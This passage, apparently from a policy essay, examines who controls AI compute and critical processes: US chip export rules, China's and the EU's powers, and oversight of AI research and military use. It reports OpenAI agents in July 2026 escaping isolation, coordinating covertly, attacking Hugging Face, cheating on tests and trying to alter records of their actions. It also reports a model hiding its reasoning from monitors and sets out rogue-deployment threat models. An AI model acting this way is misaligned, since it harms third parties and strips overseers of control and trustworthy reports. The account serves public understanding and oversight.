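The threshold may be the hardest part to negotiate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might want to hear about both, but it would be much less willing to report its own attacks. Triolo also thinks the channel will survive only if it protects sensitive information well, since a useful warning might reveal what a company's newest system can do.

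An incident channel wouldn't change how chips are divided among uses. The domestic reporting rules behind it could still help governments learn more about which AI systems do which work, but only after something had gone wrong.

Few people close to the talks expect much more. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the US–China relationship can support. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. More ambitious proposals include the AI Futures Project's plan for a temporary US–China pause in frontier research, which Semafor compared to a fairy tale. After the summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he wasn't looking to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety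 channel*.

### How the United States licenses chips

An export licence is permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer. The US Commerce Department has required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since October 2022. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which includes Nvidia's chips, made by a Taiwanese company.

The department first measures how powerful the chip is by its total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. The strictest category starts at 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length makes it harder to avoid the rule by advertising a chip's speed on longer numbers, where it does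 fewer operations per second.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country can need one, just as a sale to Shanghai does. For years, officials reviewing applications started from a presumption that they would refuse advanced chips for China. In January 2026 the department changed this to a case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its more powerful Blackwell chips don't.

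The January rule also contained something close to an international compute quota. For each type of chip, the total computing power shipped to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States. One government set this ratio and could change it alone, but it shows that a rule can tie one country's supply to another's.

On 20 November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said Chinese customers were ordering few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips. If so, demand determines how many H200s China has, rather than the licensing limit. Buyers may want a better chip, or Beijing may prefer that they buy Chinese ones.

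American officials disagree about what this implies for policy. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but he warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Both could be right, because a ban could reduce Chinese compute for several years and also give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to catch up later.

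### The November rule on renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese developers could rent advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, upload their data and train a model without importing any hardware. The export rules didn't prevent this because they mostly covered the movement of physical chips.

The US Commerce Department moved to close the remote-access gap with a rule issued on 16 November 2026, which took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The department can't easily inspect what a Malaysian data centre does for its customers, but it can refuse a licence for the centre's chips.

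Suppose a data centre operator in Malaysia wants 10,000 advanced chips and plans to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. It could once buy the chips as a Malaysian company and then choose its customers fairly freely. Now its choice of customers affects whether it gets the chips. It could turn the Chinese developer away, or apply for a licence and risk refusal.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials see as possible routes around the controls. Some American companies are exempt if they meet certain conditions. These details come from Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. Singapore's place on the list is awkward because it is also a US partner in Pax Silica.

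The best evidence that the new restrictions have an effect concerns two Chinese developers. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, before the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

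These predictions come from unnamed people who know the companies, and Reuters published them a week after the rule took effect. The prediction about Moonshot applies only if the company loses all access, and it could still find compute in Europe or use Chinese chips. Z.AI had already taken longer than planned to train GLM-5.5. American companies were also trying to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says it found almost 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns. If Chinese releases do slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing chips and how much from losing stronger models' answers.

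Releases can also become less frequent without progress slowing, because a developer that releases one model a year instead of two may put more improvements into each. Measuring the rule's effect on capability would require comparing Chinese and American models over time, and not enough time has passed to do that.

Trump also said on 20 November that the government would not let American companies build data centres outside the United States, and that it would penalise those that tried. He gave no details. Enforcing such a ban would probably raise the American share of the world's compute, and it would hurt countries that can't afford their own data centres and so hope to host American ones.

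### What China controls

China is also preparing export controls, but they would work differently. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

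The two governments therefore treat remote access in opposite ways. The United States restricts the remote use of chips, which it has and China lacks. China's draft restricts moving models abroad but not using them remotely. A Chinese company that keeps a model on servers in China can sell access to it worldwide and still control the technology, but every foreign customer uses compute inside China, where advanced chips are scarce. To serve Malaysian customers from a Malaysian data centre, a company could need a Chinese licence for the model and an American one for the chips.

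The draft has large exceptions. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export and that one purpose of the controls is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft already has some effect, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list is in force.

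China can also affect the supply of compute through the minerals used to make chips. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, including the gallium that chipmakers use, with an average world share of around 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited in The Standard. China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the American rule. A mineral ban would be an imprecise way to influence how compute is divided, since it could also raise costs for chipmakers that supply China.

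### European powers over models

The EU has little frontier compute to withhold, so it regulates the models that companies sell to Europeans. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

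The EU's AI Act uses compute only to identify powerful models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The reporting duty resembles the domestic system that Triolo says an American–Chinese incident channel would need. A developer that meets these obligations may use ten times as much compute.

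The Commission has more direct power over work than over compute. If it took a model off the European market, all the model's tasks there would have to go to another system or to a person, and the developer could use the freed chips for customers elsewhere or for research. A safety measure in Europe might therefore give the developer more compute for building its next model, depending on whether other customers were waiting for the capacity, as Anthropic says its customers are.

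It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. A company with €50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Anthropic spent several times that amount on compute in the first half of 2026. A large developer would probably worry more about losing access to the European market than about the fine.

### Public computing programmes

Some governments buy compute and share it out. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives two examples: the US National AI Research Resource and the European programme EuroHPC. Researchers apply to use the machines, and the programmes decide who gets time and how much. A university group can therefore get compute even if it could never outbid a company for it.

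The EU regulation that governs EuroHPC also sets a rule for dividing compute among governments. The EU's share of the time on each supercomputer depends on how much of the machine's cost it paid, so if it covers half the cost, it gets half the hours. The countries that paid for the rest use the remaining time. This binding international arrangement for sharing AI chips works partly because the members own the machines together and can easily count the hours.

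Garrido-Merchán analyses such programmes using the ideas of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how fishing villages and farmers manage shared resources without a private owner or an outside regulator. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that matched what people took to what they contributed, and users who could help change the rules. EuroHPC does well on the first two, at least among governments. The researchers who use the machines have less say, because others write the rules they apply under.

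The programmes are far too small to affect the division of computing power among frontier developers. An applicant given all 24,000 AI chips in Germany's Jupiter, a EuroHPC machine, for a 30-day month would have about 17 million chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic uses the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. If each Jupiter chip counts as one H100, Anthropic would use 17 million chip-hours in about 15 hours. Public machines can support academic research and small companies, but they would need to be many times larger to give a government its own frontier system.

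### How large a lead is enough?

The American case for restricting China's compute is partly about security. Bessent argues that American labs must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already used in cyberattacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made a safety argument, that a longer lead would let American developers slow down more to be careful before Chinese developers who haven't slowed down overtake them.

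Suppose the lead is 12 months, near the low end of what Trump claims. By Amodei's reasoning, American developers could slow down by up to a year without falling behind. If chip controls delay Chinese developers by another six months, American developers could slow down by up to 18 months. But the controls improve safety in this way only if American developers use some of that time. If they keep going at full speed, the lead grows and their systems are as risky as before.

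In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead of China to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead should be, and none had a clear answer. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian thinks this is because they mistake plans for achievements and count other Chinese strengths, many of which have little to do with frontier models. Some ways of extending the lead also work against the purpose of slowing down. One is to advance American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their more capable successors. This process is a large part of what a slower pace would be meant to make safer.

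The Chinese government objects to the controls themselves, and its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule. He Weiwen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times that Washington had introduced a new source of friction and should take concrete steps to remove it. Beijing says relations should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and presents its own international proposals as a way to make AI available to everyone. China's mineral bans and draft technology controls weaken this objection in principle, since they also use a strong position in one part of the supply chain to limit what others can do. The objection has more force coming from countries like Malaysia and Brazil, which had no vote on a rule that affects what data centres on their territory can buy and whom they can serve.

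It isn't clear whether the controls make an agreement more or less likely. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. McGuire points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Tighter controls could persuade Beijing that it can't win the race and should negotiate, or that Washington would use any limit on compute to keep China behind, which would give Beijing good reason to refuse one.

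## Who controls critical processes while no agreement exists?

Trump and Xi may take years to define their joint guardrails, while companies and armed forces assign work to AI systems every day. The stakes are highest in critical processes, the activities whose failure or capture would cause wide or lasting harm. These include military decisions, the response when AI agents act outside their assigned task, and AI research, much of which AI systems now carry out.

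| Question | AI research at Anthropic | US military use of AI | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work? | Researchers choose the goals, and Claude does much of the work | Commanders and officials | OpenAI staff set a test, then agents gave one another different work |
| Who supplies the compute? | Mostly cloud companies, under contract | Largely commercial cloud companies | OpenAI |
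| Who can stop it? | Anthropic's managers | Commanders and officials, though a developer can refuse to sell | OpenAI, once it noticed |
| Who would know if it went wrong? | Anthropic, and outsiders it invites in | The armed forces and a few overseers with clearance | Hugging Face, the victim, found the break-in before OpenAI did |

### AI research done by AI

At Anthropic, people still decide what to research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can work out its own approach to a vaguely described engineering problem. It can also match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is much weaker at choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

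The best outside evidence on how much this speeds up research comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and of spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

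METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

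METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. If the causes add up, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI makes 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole process takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of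 its original time, so it is only about twice as fast.

Even the 1.9 may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on the rest of research. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident about this.

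Outsiders would have trouble checking any of it. Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic hasn't released, including three it finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could say only that material was missing and that its conclusions depended on it.

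Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. A government inspector could see the details without publishing them, so the risk of helping rivals doesn't justify leaving the whole arrangement to the company.

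METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also depends on companies inviting it back, so it has some reason to accept their terms.

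Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

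Both findings could be right. Anthropic may rely more heavily on AI for research, or its unreleased models may be better at research. The two companies also use different indexes, and a 1.3-fold acceleration, which METR considers possible for Anthropic, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend over a few models. METR's finding has the advantage of coming from outsiders. DeepMind's finding has since become less clear, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the interview in late November.

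The people who could slow this work down are mostly company managers. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what its models can do. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but Anthropic itself decides how to apply the policy. The company has also introduced a waiting period before new models do capabilities research, and could presumably shorten it.

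Chip owners have less precise control because they can reduce an AI developer's total computing power but can't choose which work stops. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, Anthropic would still decide whether to cut research or service to customers.

### Military decisions

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. It is only oral, so neither government has a written text to hold the other to.

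A person can be "involved" by approving every strike, by watching a system and interrupting it when necessary, or by writing rules in advance and leaving the rest to software. If a targeting system proposes 200 targets an hour to one officer, she has 18 seconds for each and may do little more than confirm the software's choices. She is involved, but it would be hard to say that she controls the decisions. It is also unclear which decisions count as major.

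In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written summary of the meeting. A nuclear launch is rare and easy to identify, whereas the 2026 understanding seems to cover many more decisions, including ones where armed forces may want to act faster than a person can think.

The US Defense Department's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require someone to approve each shot. Much less is publicly known about which models China's armed forces use and who approves their uses.

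The US military buys AI from several developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Officials can therefore give a task to another company's model if the first one performs badly, or if its developer objects to the task.

Anthropic did object to some tasks. In a statement in February 2026, Amodei wrote that the company's contracts with the Defense Department had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the department now insisted on "any lawful use". He accepted that military decisions belong to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he refused to drop the two exceptions. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain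 risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March.

So one customer and several sellers settled the permitted uses by bargaining. A developer can refuse a use, but this does little to change what the military does if a competitor accepts. Developers are therefore under competitive pressure over permitted uses, as they are over speed. If all the sellers held to the same limits, the department would have to accept them, build its own system or compel a company to cooperate. Many people would also worry about companies having that much power, since voters can't remove the executives who would be limiting an elected government.

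Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer may see little of what it does there. Claude, for instance, became available for classified US work through Amazon's cloud and Palantir, a defence software company. The armed forces and overseers with clearance would be the first to learn of a serious mistake, and they might not be free to tell the developer, let alone another country. The public record shows that the US–China understanding is vague and unwritten, and that one government and its suppliers disagreed sharply about who sets the limits. None of this is evidence that an AI system has already made a major military decision alone.

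### When OpenAI's agents left their task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI first responded to Hugging Face's announcement.

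| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw it, and saw agents leaving each other messages |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity shut down a shared internal service | The security team opened an incident, unaware of what the messages meant |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI had repaired the service and resumed the tests |
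| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and widened their access | OpenAI didn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

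About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the message board, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, Forlini reports. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that another company was running on Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Modal said its own infrastructure was not compromised, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group that called for a congressional investigation. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data.

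The agents divided this work among themselves, without any person assigning it. Some looked for weaknesses and others coordinated. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and stopped. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

The agents also changed how OpenAI's compute was divided. OpenAI had given each agent some for its own test, but by sharing discoveries and continuing one another's work, they pooled it for a project nobody at the company had approved. They had little to gain even by their own standards. Most had already cheated to get the answers they needed and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the test's automatic scorer might catch them, but OpenAI's version didn't make the check they were worried about.

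OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents at any point, but the people who could use it lacked the information they needed. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the messages meant and let testing resume. The company already monitored the reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

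OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically, which would partly shift the power to stop an AI system to another automated system. The company also isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. No government ordered these steps, and the company's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2026).

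Hugging Face could secure its own servers and go to the police, but it had to ask OpenAI for anything more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, requested the details of the attack and $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences.

### The official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several attorneys general showed interest. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony, as crash investigators can.

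OpenAI instead invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating events between 26 June and 13 July. Except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is better than the treatment of METR's report on Anthropic, where the restrictions were mostly on what METR could publish. But OpenAI restricted what the investigators could look at. It supplied transcripts mainly from 7 to 13 July, so they could say little about earlier warnings or about the response after the attack.

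The missing weeks may matter. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts continued for weeks, and the researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the site by June. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. He asked OpenAI to list all incidents, explain the limits on the outside investigation, and say what the Safety and Security Committee knew.

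METR thinks a thorough investigation needs much more than transcripts. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. No company has to give METR this access.

Senator Josh Hawley has also opened an investigation through a Senate subcommittee, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September, according to METR's *Updates*. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell used the incident to argue for stronger federal testing of AI.

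A Kill Switch Act proposed in Congress would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. A separate bipartisan bill from six House members would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by accredited third parties.

The power to halt models would probably have done little to help Hugging Face in July. Officials could have learned of the intrusion on the 16th, when the company announced it, but nobody knew whose agents were responsible until the 20th, nine days after the break-in. Regular audits might have helped more, if an auditor had noticed that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover these tests. The power to halt models would be more useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to stop.

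The European Commission already has legal powers over AI developers and is considering using them. It plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has officially confirmed only that it is studying the companies' answers to its questions, which it received on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments.

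Anthropic's model Claude entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a set-up error at Irregular, an outside testing company, gave Claude real internet access. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in OpenAI's case because Anthropic built the model and Irregular ran the environment meant to contain it.

The Commission's powers may not cover this kind of testing. The AI Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, but its duties for models with systemic risk also cover the risks of developing them. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only, which favours OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part, and this may give the Commission a stronger case. If the exemption covers these tests, the EU would have more power over an AI model used in a European office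 than over a stronger, unreleased one that attacks a European company.

### Documented gaps and feared ones

Before the attack, METR had studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This partly happened in July, when hundreds of agents spent days on a project that no person had assigned, without OpenAI's staff knowing.

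A deployment that its developer can't shut down is still hypothetical. The agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but OpenAI controlled the chips that ran its models and could stop the tests. To keep running after a shutdown, a model would have to copy itself onto machines its developer didn't control and retain enough compute. For now, whoever supplies the compute can stop the agents if someone notices in time.

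AI research beyond human direction is also only a fear so far, though it may not be far off. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found that people direct the research at Anthropic and AI mostly assists them, but it also found some signs that AI will soon contribute more by itself. The extrapolation is weak because METR isn't sure how long the acceleration has lasted or what might slow it. However, the lack of outside access is already documented, and it would make a loss of human direction harder to detect.

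Monitoring may also become less reliable. According to Blumenthal, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models of this class use tools. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can presumably fix those, but the agents in July had already tried to alter records of their own actions. If agents get better at this, the people with the authority to stop them could remain unaware for much longer than nine days.

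## What do AI agents do when nothing divides a shared resource?

OpenAI's agents pooled their compute in July for a project nobody had approved. Researchers have run experiments on a more ordinary situation, in which several AI agents with separate tasks need the same limited resource and no rule sets each agent's share. The agents often overuse the resource until it runs out or overloads. They also leave part of it idle while some agents go without, and sometimes they do both at once.

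### Resources that run out

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test that later researchers have copied and extended. Five copies of a language model play fishermen sharing a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, and the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each catches 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, less than their combined catch of 60.

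The researchers tested 15 models in this game and in two others with the same arithmetic, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Agents overused the resource 21% less when they could talk to each other. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

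*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and added a rule that agents starve if they can't cover a fixed need each round. With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the lake shrank until supply only just matched need, 5% did. The 52.5% figure is similar to GPT-4o's score from 2024, but that doesn't show that models have stopped improving, because Rehm's definition of success is stricter and the average includes some small models.

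In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which overuse begins. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each managed an electricity user that had spare power by day and too little at night. Each agent could store power privately, add to a shared reserve, draw on that reserve or cut its own demand. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

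In each round the reserve regrows by

rS(1 − S/K)

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity (60 kWh at first) and r sets the speed. In the harshest of the four main conditions, r is 0.611, so a half-full reserve regains 9.2 kWh a round and a quarter-full one only 6.9. The agents together needed 11 kWh a round from it. If they take too much early on, the reserve regrows more slowly and the shortage gets worse.

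All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as its fastest regrowth could cover the 11 kWh. When the fastest regrowth was 10 kWh, the reserve averaged 13% to 36% below the level at which it regrows fastest, depending on the model. At 9.2 kWh, the shortfall was 39% to 58%, and the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. More reasoning helped Gemini a lot but didn't help GPT or Grok.

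The agents could have avoided this. The researchers calculated that a planner who gave all four users the same policy could keep the reserve healthy in every condition. Even four self-interested users would preserve it if they cared enough about later rounds, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The agents behaved as if the future mattered too little to them, but the experiment can't show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate.

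Larger groups seem to do worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or collective. The programs then played three games. In one, players take a small or large share of a common stock, which regrows fully if everyone takes a small share and disappears in one round if everyone takes a large one. The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher-earning users.

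| Game | Final welfare, groups of 4 | Final welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a stock that regrows | 91% | 15% |
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough players pay | 57% | 23% |

When groups are small, a few consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and they can do so well that others copy them. In a group of 64 this almost never happens, so selfish instructions spread. Collective instructions don't guarantee a good result, since 64 Gemini programs that all had them reached only 50% in the game with the common stock, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best. The programs had only two possible actions and couldn't talk, which probably made cooperation harder than it would be for agents that can negotiate.

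### Why similar agents crowd together

Unlike a lake, a chip can be used for an hour without reducing what it can do in the next, and an hour when it sits idle is lost. With this kind of resource, agents can waste capacity without being greedy or short-sighted.

Suppose ten agents have one job each and share two servers, X and Y, that can each do five jobs a round. All ten run on the same model and read the same notice that X is free, so they reason alike and all choose X. X does five jobs, the other five are left undone, and Y sits idle. If the agents next read that X is crowded, they may all move to Y and waste half the capacity again. If X were the only server, a warning about crowding could make all ten wait and leave it empty.

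| How the ten agents choose | Average number of jobs done |
|---|---|
| All choose X | 5 |
| Each has a 90% chance of choosing X | 6 |
| Each flips a fair coin | 8.8 |
| Someone sends five to each server | 10 |

A shared preference for X is enough to waste capacity, even if the agents don't all choose X. Although coin flips give the agents no new information, they waste much less capacity because the agents' choices no longer depend on the same notice.

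*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment similar to this example. Sixteen agents each had to finish a job on one of two servers before a deadline. Server A, which had failed and recovered, had room for six jobs a round, and server B had room for two. The status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as down.

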